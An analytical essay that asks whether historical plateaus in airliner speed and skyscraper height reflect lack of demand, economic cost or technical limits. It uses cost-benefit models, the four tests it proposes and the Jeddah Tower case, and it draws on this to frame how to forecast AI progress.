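# Demand, motivation and technical limits in the pace of large engineering projects, and what they imply for forecasts of AI

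## The question and how a case can be tested

During the twentieth century, several measures of engineering progress rose fast and then stopped rising. The building that became the world's tallest in 1931 held the record for about four decades. Landings on the Moon ended in 1972, three years after they began. Airliners cruise a little more slowly than they did in the 1960s. In MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* (2009), the aeronautics professor Mark Drela explains why airliners then in service flew at 480 to 510 knots when the Boeing 707 had flown at 525.

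Frontier performance is the best value anyone has yet reached on such a measure, and a plateau is a period of years in which that value does not rise. Some writers attribute plateaus to technical difficulty. Others attribute them to a lack of demand, meaning that customers, investors or governments were unwilling to pay for more performance even though engineers could have supplied it. The disagreement matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), because past plateaus are often cited as a reason not to extrapolate a steep curve. Forecasters should ask who will pay for more capable AI if those plateaus came from a lack of demand, and look for technical obstacles if they came from physical limits.

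### The argument from demand

In *Web Design* (Idle Words, 2014), a talk to designers, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski imagines a Boeing engineer in 1965 trying to picture air travel fifty years later. The engineer was born around the time of the first powered flights. In his boyhood, the Junkers G-24 carried 14 passengers at 170 km/h. The DC-3 of the 1930s reached 333 km/h, the Stratocruiser of the 1940s 480 km/h, and the 707 of the 1950s nearly 1,000 km/h. Taking 1925 as the date for the Junkers and 1958 for the 707, airliner speed doubled about every 13 years. At that rate, it would have reached about 20,000 km/h by 2014. The Boeing 787, which Cegłowski describes as the most advanced airliner of 2014, flies at around 900 km/h.

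Cegłowski argues that the technology worked. The Valkyrie bomber and the SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft both flew at Mach 3, three times the speed of sound, and Concorde carried passengers at Mach 2 for a quarter of a century. He first blames rising costs, because faster aircraft needed exotic materials and vast amounts of fuel. He also blames externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who are neither buyer nor seller. Supersonic aircraft produced sonic booms, and their exhaust threatened the ozone layer. Finally, he argues that the existing aircraft were good enough, because few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours when they could already do it in six.

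These reasons make the strongest argument together. Speeds can stop rising without anyone disliking speed, if each further gain costs more than the last and saves fewer hours, and bystanders start to object. The engineer's chart of speeds showed none of this. It recorded what airlines had bought, but he read it as a record of what engineers could do.

Scott Alexander made a broader version of the case on his blog Slate Star Codex (2014). He argued that technology moves towards whatever is useful and profitable, and that futurists go wrong because they do not ask whether anybody would reasonably pay for what they imagine. Antarctica is a better place to live than Mars, but hardly anyone lives there. Alexander allows for exceptions in which a government or a tycoon pays for something unprofitable, and he counts subsidies for solar power as a successful one. This exception is large because it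 covers the Moon landings.

The argument has a mixed record as a forecasting tool. Cegłowski predicted that computers and the internet would level off as aircraft had, and he described progress in AI as slow and linear. In 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* that exponential trends can collapse when they reach a physical limit or when there is no economic reason to continue them. He also called the success of deep learning an isolated event. AI has since advanced far beyond what either man expected. They were right that exponential trends can end, but they could not use that to predict which trend would stop next.

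### The objection from physics

A critic can accept every fact in Cegłowski's story and still explain it by physics. Drag rises roughly with the square of speed, as Slate explained in an article on the same puzzle, so a plane that flies 10 percent faster meets about 21 percent more drag. Near the speed of sound, drag rises even more steeply. Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier*, a history of the Mach 3 projects, describes how shock waves carry away energy and greatly reduce a supersonic plane's fuel economy. Drela names fuel economy as the main reason for today's speeds. Modern engines with large front fans work best at lower speeds, and a slower aircraft needs less wing sweep, which makes it smaller, lighter and cheaper.

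On this view, "no demand" means "too hard at the price". If a supersonic seat had cost the same as a subsonic one, and made no more noise, airlines would presumably have filled it. Passengers turned down the fare, but much of that fare was due to physics. *Beyond the Plateau* (Willems, 2025) argues that technologies meet economic limits before physical ones, and it contains the same ambiguity. Its example is a particle collider 100 kilometres around, which physicists could build but which may never exist because nobody can justify the expense. One could say that governments do not want the collider enough, or that physics has made the next discovery very expensive.

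Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed a group of studies that had found market demand to be the dominant influence on innovation. They judged many of the findings invalid because most of the studies defined "demand factors" so broadly that the term included influences that had little to do with market demand as economists define it. They concluded that demand and supply are both crucial. The same criticism applies to calling every cancelled project a failure of demand, because a project that nobody will fund at its actual cost might find a funder at half the cost.

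Both camps agree that making airliners faster cost more than people would pay for the extra speed. They disagree about what would have had to change for speeds to keep rising, and that question can be investigated.

### Technical, economic and legal limits

Brian Potter, who writes about construction, distinguishes three limits on building in Works in Progress' *Why skyscrapers are so short*. The technical limit is the most that anyone could build with the knowledge and materials of the time, whatever it cost. The economic limit is the point beyond which one more unit of performance costs more than anyone will pay for it. The legal limit is the most that law or regulation allows.

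Potter uses the car as an illustration. The first production car, the Benz Velo, was also the fastest, at about 12 miles per hour, so at first people could buy cars nearly as fast as engineers could make them. By the 1940s the technical limit was far above the economic one. Specially built test cars had come near 375 miles per hour, while the fastest production cars did somewhat over 100. Fast cars also endanger people outside them, and Connecticut had already set the first American speed limit in 1901, at 12 miles per hour in cities. That year's most popular car, the Oldsmobile Curved Dash, could do about 20.

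Potter describes a common sequence in which a new technology starts out close to its technical limit, cheaper and less capable versions then take over the market, and regulation follows once the technology is good enough to disturb people nearby. The technical, economic and legal limits also affect one another. Potter treats the economic height of buildings as a function of their physical height, so a technical advance normally raises both. A law can also limit a technology by reducing the revenue it can earn. Many countries banned supersonic flight over land, which left Concorde legal but removed most of the routes on which a larger fleet might have covered its costs.

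AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) lists further causes, including a basic design reaching its limits, changes in the price of inputs such as fuel, and research effort shifting elsewhere, as it did in the Second World War. Most of these change either the cost or the value of an improvement.

### Where builders stop

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Invention*, thought that cost and demand together determine an invention's profitability, "like the two blades of a scissors". New scientific knowledge lowers the expected cost of an invention, and greater need raises the expected revenue. Some of the writers he surveyed traced inventions to social need and others to the stock of knowledge, and he thought both sides overstated their case. Several inventors produced working steamboats within a few years of one another because, by the late eighteenth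 century, the knowledge was sufficiently advanced and the need was pressing.

By the same reasoning, builders increase a measure such as speed until the marginal cost equals the marginal benefit to buyers. Suppose an airline flies a 6,000 km route, passengers will pay $30 for each hour saved, and fuel costs $100 per passenger at 900 km/h and varies with the square of speed. These figures are invented, but the cost and benefit curves have realistic shapes below the speed of sound.

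| Increase in speed (km/h) | Hours saved | Worth to a passenger | Extra fuel cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 to 800 | 1.07 | $32 | $19 |
| 800 to 900 | 0.83 | $25 | $21 |
| 900 to 1,000 | 0.67 | $20 | $23 |
| 1,000 to 1,100 | 0.55 | $16 | $26 |
| 1,100 to 1,200 | 0.45 | $14 | $28 |

The airline stops at 900 km/h because the next step would cost $23 and bring in $20. If passengers grow richer, so that an hour is worth $60 to them, every figure in the third column doubles and the airline goes up to 1,100 km/h. If engineers instead halve the fuel bill, every figure in the last column halves and the airline again goes up to 1,100 km/h. The same increase in speed can therefore come from demand moving the benefit curve or technology moving the cost curve. Similarly, the best speed falls to about 700 km/h if either fuel doubles in price or an hour loses half its value.

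If an hour of the passenger's time is worth *h*, the distance is *D* and fuel for the trip costs *kv*² at speed *v*, then time and fuel together cost *hD/v* + *kv*². This sum is smallest where *v*³ = *hD*/2*k*. For a given distance, the best speed depends only on the ratio of *h* to *k*, so we cannot separate the two explanations from a record of speeds alone. Progress is also hard to sustain, because doubling the best speed requires either the value of an hour to rise eightfold or the cost of fuel to fall to an eighth. Speeds can therefore level off without any dramatic change in the value of time or the cost of fuel.

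In this example, a traveller would choose 2,000 km/h over 900 only if they valued an hour at more than about $107, and drag from shock waves would raise that figure. Some travellers do value their time that highly, and Concorde served them. But a manufacturer must also recover the cost of designing the aircraft, and a small group of rich passengers may not buy enough seats to cover it.

Adner and Levinthal (2001), in *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution*, built a computer simulation of a market in which buyers differ in this way. Each consumer finds the product worthless below some minimum level of performance, and above that level will pay less and less for further improvements. Eventually the market consists of "technologically satisfied" consumers, who will pay almost no premium for anything better.

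This is a formal version of Cegłowski's "good enough", but in the simulation it does not stop progress. A satisfied consumer still picks the better of two products at the same price, so competing firms keep improving them. Adner and Levinthal point to personal computers, whose power more than quadrupled between 1992 and 1996 while the average price stayed around $2,000. "Good enough" therefore explains a halt only if the next improvement is also expensive to make, as it was for airliners but not for computers in the 1990s.

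### Three meanings of "interest"

When people say that the public "lost interest" in the Moon or in supersonic travel, as they often do, "interest" can mean customers' willingness to pay, citizens' approval, or the resolve of a government or firm to finish a project. Each of these can change without the others. Alexander says the people who funded the Moon landing mainly wanted to beat the Soviet Union, whatever reasons everyone else had for enjoying it, so public enthusiasm could have lasted for decades without replacing that motive.

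The American supersonic airliner, or SST, shows the effect of public opposition. According to Invention & Technology, the project's funding passed the Senate by 58 votes to 22 as late as 1969, but the House of Representatives rejected it by 215 to 204 in March 1971. Critics had doubted all along that airlines would buy many of the planes. Between the two votes, an organised environmental movement grew, as did demand for Congress to spend the money on housing and mass transit. The White House, the aerospace industry and the labour unions supported the SST to the end.

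Parts of the same government can also differ in how much they want a project. In the 1960s the Air Force wanted 93 F-12B interceptors, a fighter version of the SR-71, and Congress repeatedly voted money for them. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, thought that cheaper aircraft would meet the Soviet threat and refused to spend it. Saying that "America" lacked interest in a Mach 3 fighter would hide the disagreement between McNamara and the plane's supporters in the Air Force and Congress, which decided the outcome.

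The essay *To Increase Progress, Increase Desire* takes the simpler view that regulation gives way when a majority of people want something. That may hold in the long run for things that most people would use. It is a poor guide to a project like the SST, which would have saved a few million potential passengers some hours while exposing many more people to sonic booms.

### Four tests

Four questions help to separate the explanations in a particular case. None is decisive alone, and each can mislead in its own way.

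One way to test a case is to ask whether anyone had already built beyond the plateau. If so, the technical limit was higher than what people were buying. Aviation passes easily because an experimental American aircraft, the X-2, reached Mach 3.2 in 1956. It then went out of control in a turn, and its pilot, Milburn Apt, died. Such a flight proves that the speed is possible, but it is little evidence of whether an airline could offer it every day. The YF-12A, the prototype of the interceptor McNamara didn't want, is better evidence because it did its intended job in tests, flying at Mach 3.2 and bringing down a drone bomber 120 miles away. To count, an example must meet the safety and reliability its users would require, and its cost should also be on record.

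The order of events also helps identify the cause. If funding is withdrawn while the engineering is going well, technical failure is an unlikely cause. The B-70 Valkyrie programme is an example. Aerodynamicists published a way to use shock waves for lift in 1956, North American Aviation won the contract with a design based on it at the end of 1957, and in 1959 the White House cut a planned fleet of 62 bombers to a prototype, largely because missiles could do the same work. The SST is harder to interpret. Boeing won the design competition in 1966 and found a year and a half later that its aircraft was too heavy and its range too short. The project was cancelled after that, which suggests technical trouble, but the Senate's vote in favour by a wide margin also came after the discovery. The dates of intermediate events are therefore needed as well as the first and last. Funders also act on expectations,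 so they may withdraw before a project's difficulties become public.

A third sign is a shift of effort to another measure. After 1970 airliners became quieter and burned less fuel, and fighter designers turned to agility and electronics. Engineers in these fields still had ideas, so a general lack of them cannot explain why speeds stopped rising. But the shift does not show that buyers stopped valuing speed, since engineers also turn away from a measure when it becomes too expensive to improve. Brooks gives the example of the iPod. The storage in one costing $400 or less rose from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007, and the trend pointed to 160,000 by 2017, when the best iPhone held 256. Brooks thinks that people had all the storage they needed. But phones also use flash memory, which, as Cegłowski notes, sacrifices capacity for speed, efficiency and durability, so the slowdown may reflect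 the change of technology as well as satisfied demand. Effort can also move to a different field. In *Shaping the future*, a talk from 2007, the novelist Charles Stross observed that people around 1950 expected progress to mean faster transport, but that the large gains came in computing.

The most direct evidence comes from cases in which funding returned while the technology stayed the same. In the invented airline example, this means doubling the value of an hour and keeping the fuel bill fixed. If frontier performance then rises, a lack of money had been holding it down, and if it doesn't, technical difficulty becomes the better explanation. Tall buildings are a promising case because Potter finds that the basic physical limits on their height have changed little since the early twentieth century. In other fields, money also pays for research, so new funding and new technology tend to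 arrive together, and one has to check whether the revived project relied only on knowledge that existed before the plateau.

In many cases the money never came back, so this test cannot be applied. A slow restart also does not prove that the task was always hard, because skills and equipment disappear during a pause. For example, late in 1966 McNamara proposed to scrap the tooling for the SR-71, much of which could also have been used to build the F-12B. Lockheed's engineers resisted for three years and tried to hide the tools, but by early 1970 workers had cut up the large jigs for scrap.

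## Skyscraper heights

The Empire State Building opened in New York in 1931 at 381 metres, and nobody completed a taller building for about four decades, according to *The Economics of Record-Breaking Height*, a financial history of record-breaking towers.

| Completed | Building | Height | Gain on the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Woolworth Building, New York | 241 m | 28 m |
| 1930 | Bank of Manhattan Building, New York | 283 m | 42 m |
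| 1930 | Chrysler Building, New York | 319 m | 36 m |
| 1931 | Empire State Building, New York | 381 m | 62 m |
| 1973 | One World Trade Center, New York | 417 m | 36 m |
| 1974 | Sears (now Willis) Tower, Chicago | 442 m | 25 m |
| 1998 | Petronas Towers, Kuala Lumpur | 452 m | 10 m |
| 2004 | Taipei 101, Taipei | 508 m | 56 m |
| 2010 | Burj Khalifa, Dubai | 828 m | 320 m |

The record height for a skyscraper was 119 metres in 1899 and grew by 3.7 percent a year until 1931. Between 1931 and 2004 it grew by only 0.4 percent a year, so the towers of the 1970s interrupted a long period of slow growth more than they ended it. The Burj Khalifa then added more to the record than all the earlier record-setting buildings since 1909 combined.

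AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* measures jumps in record height by extending the earlier trend and counting how many years early each record came. The Empire State Building was 10 years early and the Burj Khalifa 90. At the average pace of the preceding century, builders would have needed about 96 years to add the height the Burj Khalifa added in six.

Those figures are for buildings, which people must be able to occupy. Among all freestanding structures, including towers and chimneys, the Burj Khalifa was only about 30 years early. Including masts held up by guy wires removes the plateau after 1931. Such masts were the tallest structures on land from 1954 to 2008, and the KVLY-TV mast of 1963 reached 628.8 metres, 65 percent more than the Empire State Building. The record for buildings also depends on how height is measured. The Petronas Towers took it on architectural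 height, which includes spires but not antennas, although their highest floor is lower than the Sears Tower's.

Another measure is the tallest building completed each year, whether or not it set a record, which the economist Jason Barr tracks in a blog post (Barr 2017). In the 1950s the year's tallest building was typically a little over 175 metres. By the 1990s buildings above 300 metres were common, and by 2017 the benchmark was 500 metres. After the war, builders were therefore working steadily back towards a record far above the height of their own buildings. The Empire State Building held the world record for an unusually long time, since *The Economics of Skyscrapers* (Ahlfeldt and Barr 2021) found that the median holder kept it for six years.

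### What makes height difficult

Until the late nineteenth century, stairs and masonry kept buildings low. Tenants paid less for floors they had to climb to, and taller buildings needed thicker load-bearing walls at the base. The 16-storey Monadnock Building in Chicago has walls six feet thick at its base. Safe lifts and steel frames removed both obstacles. According to Ahlfeldt and Barr, the key inventions were in place by the early 1890s, and developers have since chosen heights mainly by weighing costs against revenues.

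Wind accounts for much of the cost. A tower can be treated as a beam with one end fixed in the ground and the wind pushing equally on every metre of its height *H*. The total force and its average distance from the ground both grow in proportion to *H*, so the bending moment at the base (force times distance) grows with *H*². The sway at the top is *qH*⁴/(8*EI*), where *q* is the force per metre, *E* is the stiffness of the material, and *I* measures how far the structure spreads out from its centre line. With nothing else changed, a tower of the Burj Khalifa's height would have 4.7 times the bending moment of one the height of the Empire State Building and would sway 22 times as far. The building's weight would grow only in proportion to its height.

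Stronger concrete helps a tower carry weight but does little to stop it swaying, as Potter explains in Works in Progress. Engineers therefore try to increase *I*, the second moment of area, which measures how well the shape of the tower's cross-section resists bending. A piece of steel's contribution to *I* grows with the square of its distance from the centre, so columns around the edge resist wind better than the same columns spread across the floor. In the 1960s Fazlur Khan and Leslie Robertson used this principle to design buildings that behave like hollow tubes. The Sears Tower, which was built this way, needed 161 kg of steel per square metre of floor, compared with 205 kg in the shorter Empire State Building. Engineers had known the theory for some time, but they adopted it only once mainframe computers let them simulate and test the designs.

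Lifts also take up a larger share of each floor as a building gets taller, because the developer must provide enough of them for the busiest time of day, usually noon in an office building, and the shafts for the upper floors pass through the lower ones. Transfer floors and double-decker cars reduce the loss but don't remove it. A wider building would be stiffer, but much of its space would be far from a window. Sears wanted very large lower floors for its phone banks and mail-order business, and their dark interiors later made the tower less valuable. Record-breaking towers have become more slender instead. The Empire State Building is about three times as tall as its base is wide, and the Burj Khalifa at least nine times.

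Potter cites an engineering estimate that a steel-framed building could reach about 3,000 metres if it had to support only its own weight, and about half that if it also had to withstand sideways forces. A 1930 book already put the limit at about a mile. If these estimates are roughly right, the Empire State Building reached only a quarter of the height that was technically possible.

### The most profitable height

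Critics were calling the new towers freaks when the economist W. C. Clark and the architect J. L. Kingston wrote *The Skyscraper*, a book mainly about the economics of tall buildings. They designed a hypothetical office building for a large lot opposite Grand Central Station, priced everything from bricks to lifts, and found that 63 storeys gave the best return. The American Institute of Steel Construction, which had an obvious interest in the answer, paid for the work. Barr (2018) points out that they studied only one lot, and that the optimism of the late 1920s may have inflated the rents and land values they used.

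Ahlfeldt and Barr give a general version of the calculation. Suppose that the rent for a square metre on floor *S* is *aS*ʷ, where *a* reflects how desirable the location is and *w* how much more tenants pay to be higher up. Averaged over a building of height *S*, the rent is *aS*ʷ/(1 + *w*). Suppose also that construction costs *cS*ᵗ per square metre, so that *t* measures how fast the unit cost rises with height. For each unit of land, the developer's profit before paying for the land is

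*aS*¹⁺ʷ/(1 + *w*) − *cS*¹⁺ᵗ.

Profit is greatest at the height where one more floor brings in exactly what it costs, which means *aS*ʷ = *c*(1 + *t*)*S*ᵗ. The factor (1 + *t*) appears because an extra floor also makes the floors beneath it more expensive, for instance by requiring stronger columns. Solving for *S* gives a best height of *a*/(*c*(1 + *t*)) raised to the power 1/(*t* − *w*). An optimum exists only if *t* is larger than *w*, because otherwise each new floor would be more profitable than the last.

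Because *t* − *w* is small, the power is large. Ahlfeldt and Barr estimated *t* from the construction costs of buildings around the world, and *w* by comparing floors within the same building. For their simulations, they chose rounder values that also drew on other studies. The table shows how much taller the most profitable building becomes when rents rise by 10 percent relative to costs.

| Values from Ahlfeldt and Barr | *t* | *w* | Gain in height |
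|---|---|---|---|
| Offices, their own estimates | 0.25 | 0.033 | 55% |
| Housing, their own estimates | 0.56 | 0.07 | 21% |
| Offices, values used in simulations | 0.50 | 0.03 | 22% |
| Housing, values used in simulations | 0.55 | 0.07 | 22% |

The 55 percent figure is sensitive to the values of *w* and *t*. If *w* for offices were 0.086, as in one American sample that Ahlfeldt and Barr cite, the figure would be 79 percent. They find that *t* increases with height, from about 0.1 in buildings of up to nine floors, and other work with the same data gives higher values of *t* for very tall towers. Around 20 percent is a safer guess for a building near the record.

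Even so, the best height is far more sensitive to money than the best speed was in the invented airline example, where the value of an hour had to rise eightfold to double the best speed. On the values in the table, a rise of 16 to 40 percent in rents relative to costs would double the best height, and a fall of 10 percent would lower it by at least about a fifth. Economic trouble could therefore stop towers from getting taller for years without any change in engineering.

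### Depression, war and an early record

The stock market crashed in October 1929, when the Chrysler Building was nearly finished and work on the Empire State Building was about to begin. So many of the Empire State Building's offices were vacant in the 1930s that people called it the "Empty State Building". Ahlfeldt and Barr found that American skyscraper completions follow economic growth with a lag of three to five years. The year's tallest buildings did not begin to approach the heights of the late 1920s until the 1950s, so depression and war can explain about half of the plateau.

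The Empire State Building's height record dated from the top of a boom, and it survived the prosperous 1950s and 1960s partly because it was so high to begin with. The building's planners had calculated that 75 storeys would be the most profitable height, but the finished building has 102. A developer in 1955 who wanted only profit had no reason to match it, even if rents had fully recovered.

The building was nevertheless a reasonable investment. Ahlfeldt and Barr reconstructed its cash flows from archives and annual reports and found that, up to 2009, it returned 5.4 percent a year above the risk-free rate, against 4.3 percent for the stock market. *The Economics of Record-Breaking Height* estimates that New York's record-breaking towers between 1890 and 1931 had expected returns of about 8 percent on average and never below 5 percent. These figures suggest that such towers were not follies,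 but they are average returns on whole buildings, and a tower that is profitable overall can still lose money on its top 25 floors.

Cost was another reason for the delay. In the old steel-framed boxes, the steel needed to resist wind rose steeply with height, an effect Khan called the "premium for height". Potter thinks the economic limit on height has changed as little as the technical one. But Ahlfeldt and Barr tentatively infer from the relation between land prices and building heights in New York and Chicago that the cost of height fell by about 2 percent a year over the century. The two views are compatible if engineers made ordinary tall buildings cheaper without greatly raising the maximum height. If costs did fall throughout the plateau, engineering alone is a weaker explanation for why nobody broke the record.

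### Profit or prestige

Developers in the late 1920s openly competed to build the world's tallest building. *A game-theoretic analysis of skyscrapers* (Helsley and Strange, 2008) models such a contest by adding a prize for being tallest to the ordinary profits from rent. Every competitor pays for its extra floors but only one wins the prize, so the contest can waste much of the prize's value. A builder who moves first may also add floors to discourage others from competing. Such pre-emption would produce a sudden jump in the record height followed by a long plateau, like the one after 1931.

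Ahlfeldt and Barr doubt that prestige matters much outside a few cities. They reason that if vanity determined the height of a city's tallest building, the height of the second-tallest would be a poor guide to it. Across 859 cities, *The Economics of Record-Breaking Height* reports a correlation of 0.93 between the two heights and a median difference of 11 percent. This is good evidence against vanity producing a single building far taller than the rest, but weaker evidence against a contest, because rivals trying to beat each other will both build too high. The Empire State Building would have looked normal by this test because of the Chrysler Building, even though their developers were racing.

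Some studies test whether cities compete over skyscraper height. Barr (2010), in *Skyscrapers and Skylines*, found that New York and Chicago influenced each other's skyscrapers between 1885 and 2007. *The economics of China’s between-city height competition* examines Chinese skyscrapers built between 2004 and 2019. It finds that a city whose tallest building was just shorter than its rival's was more likely to build a taller one than a city whose tallest building was just ahead. Cities just behind and just ahead should have similar economies, so the abrupt difference in what they built is good evidence that rank itself matters.

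Prestige can bring in money. The Burj Khalifa is the obvious candidate for a tower built for prestige, and people cannot occupy the top 29 percent of it. Its observation deck earns $150–200 million a year, while the tower cost an estimated $1.5 billion to build. A view of the tower also adds about 14 percent to the price of a nearby home. The developer, Emaar, could collect part of that gain because it had acquired a former military base and built a whole district there. If it had owned only a single lot in Manhattan, the gain would have gone to the neighbours.

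In the algebra above, such income raises the return to height, so the most profitable tower may be much taller than office rents alone would justify. It also makes profit and prestige harder to separate as motives. Emaar may have wanted the record for its own sake, but tourists and homebuyers were also willing to pay for it.

Most of the other recent record-breakers had sponsors with similarly broad aims. A public agency, the Port Authority, built the World Trade Center to revive lower Manhattan, and New York State rented about a fifth of the space to help fill it. Malaysia's state oil company has its headquarters in the Petronas Towers. Taipei 101 came about because the city's mayor, Chen Shui-bian, wanted Taipei to have the world's tallest building. Sears was the last company to take the record only because it needed a very large headquarters.

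### Zoning

A large gap between the price of a floor and its marginal cost suggests that something is stopping builders from going higher. Glaeser, Gyourko and Saks (2005), in *Why is Manhattan So Expensive?*, used this reasoning to measure the effect of regulation. Manhattan condominiums were selling for more than $600 a square foot, while adding another floor cost at most $300 a square foot.

Monopoly is an unlikely explanation for the gap, because New York State alone had more than 1,000 firms building apartments. Technical limits don't seem to explain it either. The share of new Manhattan apartments in buildings of more than 20 storeys fell from 80 percent in the 1970s to 44 percent in the 1990s, although engineers still knew how to build them. The housing estimates in the table imply that if the price is twice the marginal cost, a building would have to be about four times as tall for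 its marginal cost to reach that price. The actual increase would be smaller, because prices would fall as builders added apartments, but the estimate suggests how tightly the rules restrict ordinary buildings.

Some restriction is justified, since tall buildings block views and crowd the streets. Harvard Magazine's *Mugged on Park Avenue* (2004) reports researchers' estimate that a tax of about 17.5 percent would cover these externalities, with 12.5 points of it for lost views. The actual burden of regulation was two to three times too high. *The skyscraper revolution* (Ahlfeldt, Baum-Snow and Jedwab, 2023) estimates that height rules have prevented cities worldwide from realising about three quarters of the potential welfare gains from tall buildings.

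Legal limits therefore explain the height of ordinary buildings in expensive cities well, but they explain the world record poorly, because a record needs only one willing city and several governments have actively wanted one. New York's 1916 zoning code forced buildings to step back as they rose but set no maximum height over a quarter of the lot, and the Empire State Building was built under it. Chicago capped heights at 130 feet in 1893, which kept it out of the early contest, but by the 1970s its rules allowed the Sears Tower.

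### Jeddah Tower

The next record will probably go to Jeddah Tower in Saudi Arabia, which is designed to be just over 1,000 metres tall. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal announced it in August 2011 and promised to build it in 36 months. Construction began in 2013 and stopped in January 2018 with 63 floors complete. According to El Cronista's *Construction resumes on the world’s tallest building*, the owners halted work because of problems with a contractor during an anti-corruption campaign, and the pandemic then prolonged the delay. In October 2024 the developer signed a new agreement worth 7.2 billion riyals ($1.9 billion) with the Saudi Binladin Group, and work resumed in January 2025.

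By late October 2026, Jeddah Tower had reached its 121st floor and a height of 484 metres, its contractor told Kim (2026) in *Future world's tallest building about to hit major construction milestone*. The contractor was adding about four floors a month and expected to pass 500 metres around Thanksgiving. At the start of December, TradeArabia's *Jeddah Tower on track for two major milestones* (2026) reported that the tower had yet to reach that height.

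Sources disagree about when the tower will be finished. Gulf News' *Jeddah Tower crosses 116 floors, aims for completion by end-2028* (2026) reported that the developer's chief executive had moved the target from August 2028 to late 2028 because of rising costs. A month later, one of the architects told Kim that August was "nominally" still on track. At four floors a month, the rest of the 157 planned floors would take about nine months, leaving more than a year for the spire and the interior. The later date looks feasible if the project keeps its funding and its contractor, which it did not do last time.

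The floors are about four metres apart, so about a third of the finished tower will be above the top floor. Zawya's *Jeddah Tower expected to rise to at least 167 stories* gives a larger number of floors, which changes the proportion only slightly. As with the Burj Khalifa, the owners are paying for a lot of height that they can't rent out.

Architects have drawn mile-high versions of Jeddah Tower, and *The Economics of Record-Breaking Height* mentions plans for buildings of up to two kilometres. Barr told City Journal that he expects someone to build a mile-high tower eventually, as technology makes height cheaper. The current record of 828 metres has stood for 16 years, well above the median of six years.

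### Applying the four tests

Nobody had built an occupied tower beyond 381 metres before the 1970s, so the first test gives a weaker result here than it did for aircraft. The KVLY-TV mast shows that engineers could hold a structure up at 629 metres, but cables keep the mast upright, and it has no offices, lifts or tenants to keep comfortable. The mile-high estimate of 1930 was an untested calculation. There is good evidence that engineers could have built somewhat higher, since they put up the Empire State Building without serious trouble, but how much higher is uncertain.

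The order of events suggests that a lack of demand caused the first half of the plateau. Builders broke the height record three times in 1930 and 1931, and then tenants and funding disappeared, with no failed tower in between. The cause of the plateau's end is less clear. The 100-storey John Hancock Center in Chicago, the first building with a framed tube, opened in 1969, and the World Trade Center used the same idea to take the record a few years later. Cheaper structures and a public sponsor arrived at nearly the same time, so one cannot attribute the new record to either alone.

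Effort also shifted from height to other improvements. Better glass, fluorescent lighting and air conditioning changed post-war offices more than any increase in height did. Fluorescent lamps let people work far from a window, which raised the usable share of a skyscraper's floor space from 65 percent to as much as 80 percent. One would expect this if developers wanted floor space and saw height as only one way to get it.

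Dubai provides the best evidence of what happens when money returns. Ahlfeldt and Barr note that the Burj Khalifa's design, in which three wings brace a central core, goes back to the 1970s. The biggest change by the 2000s was that a developer with a whole district to sell was ready to pay for a tower 320 metres taller than any other. The evidence is imperfect because engineers had also developed stronger concrete and better wind-tunnel methods, and building in Dubai was cheap, at about $9 million a floor, against $37 million for the Bank of America Tower in Manhattan (Barr, 2018). Still, neither better concrete nor cheap labour appeared suddenly enough to account for a jump of 90 years.

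Jeddah Tower comes closer to a clean experiment, though only for one building. It stood at 63 floors for seven years because its owners had fallen out with a contractor during a political purge, not because buyers had lost interest. Construction resumed when the developer signed a new contract, with the basic design unchanged. Engineers have since found a way to pump concrete to the full height with a single system, but this was not the reason for the restart, since they had originally planned to pump it in stages. When only one or two sponsors in the world are willing to pay for a record, trouble at a single firm can delay a new one for years.

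## Airliner speeds

Airliner speeds nearly tripled between the DC-3 of the 1930s and the Boeing 707, and have since fallen from the 707's 525 knots to between 480 and 510. Ignoring climb and descent, a 707 would cover the 5,600 km between London and New York in 5.8 hours, while a modern aircraft takes 5.9 to 6.3 hours, which is 10 to 30 minutes longer.

Concorde is the main exception. It raised the top speed of airliners in service to twice the speed of sound in 1976, but when it retired in 2003, the fastest airliner in service was again slower than the fastest of the 1960s. Unlike a tower, which needs no further spending to keep its record, an airliner keeps its record only while an airline is willing to fly it.

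### Why jets settled below the speed of sound

In steady level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag. The engines must therefore supply a thrust of *W*/(*L*/*D*), where *W* is the aircraft's weight and *L*/*D* is the ratio of its lift to its drag. Suppose that an engine burns *c* kilograms of fuel an hour for each kilogram of thrust. Dividing by the speed *V* gives the fuel burned per kilometre, and because the aircraft gets lighter as it goes, adding up the whole flight gives a range of

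*R* = (*V*/*c*) × (*L*/*D*) × ln(*W*₀/*W*₁),

where *W*₀ is the weight at the start and *W*₁ the weight at the end. Engineers call this the Breguet equation, after the French aircraft builder Louis Breguet.

Speed is in the numerator, so up to a point a faster jet goes further on the same fuel. If it climbs into thinner air, it can fly faster at the same lift-to-drag ratio, so it needs the same thrust for less time. The imaginary airline whose fuel bill grew with the square of speed in effect kept its planes at one height. Real jets avoided much of that cost by climbing, which helps explain why speeds rose so quickly in the 1950s.

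Climbing stops helping as an aircraft nears the speed of sound, which is between about 575 and 600 knots at the altitudes where jets cruise. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so some of it is supersonic when the aircraft is at Mach 0.8 or 0.85. That air slows down through a shock wave, which wastes energy and disturbs the flow behind it. This adds wave drag, which grows so steeply that *L*/*D* soon falls faster than *V* rises. Range per tonne of fuel peaks just before that happens, and designers choose a cruising speed close to the peak.

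Sweeping the wings back delays the shock waves because, to a first approximation, only the part of the airflow at right angles to the wing's leading edge matters. The 707's wings were swept back 35 degrees and the Boeing 777's are swept back 31.6, according to the MIT School of Engineering. That part of the flow is 82 percent of the airspeed for the 707 and 85 percent for the 777, so if the wings were otherwise identical, the rise in drag would begin at a speed about 4 percent lower on the 777. Aerodynamicists have since found better wing profiles that could have made up the difference, but designers mostly used them to make wings thicker, lighter and less swept.

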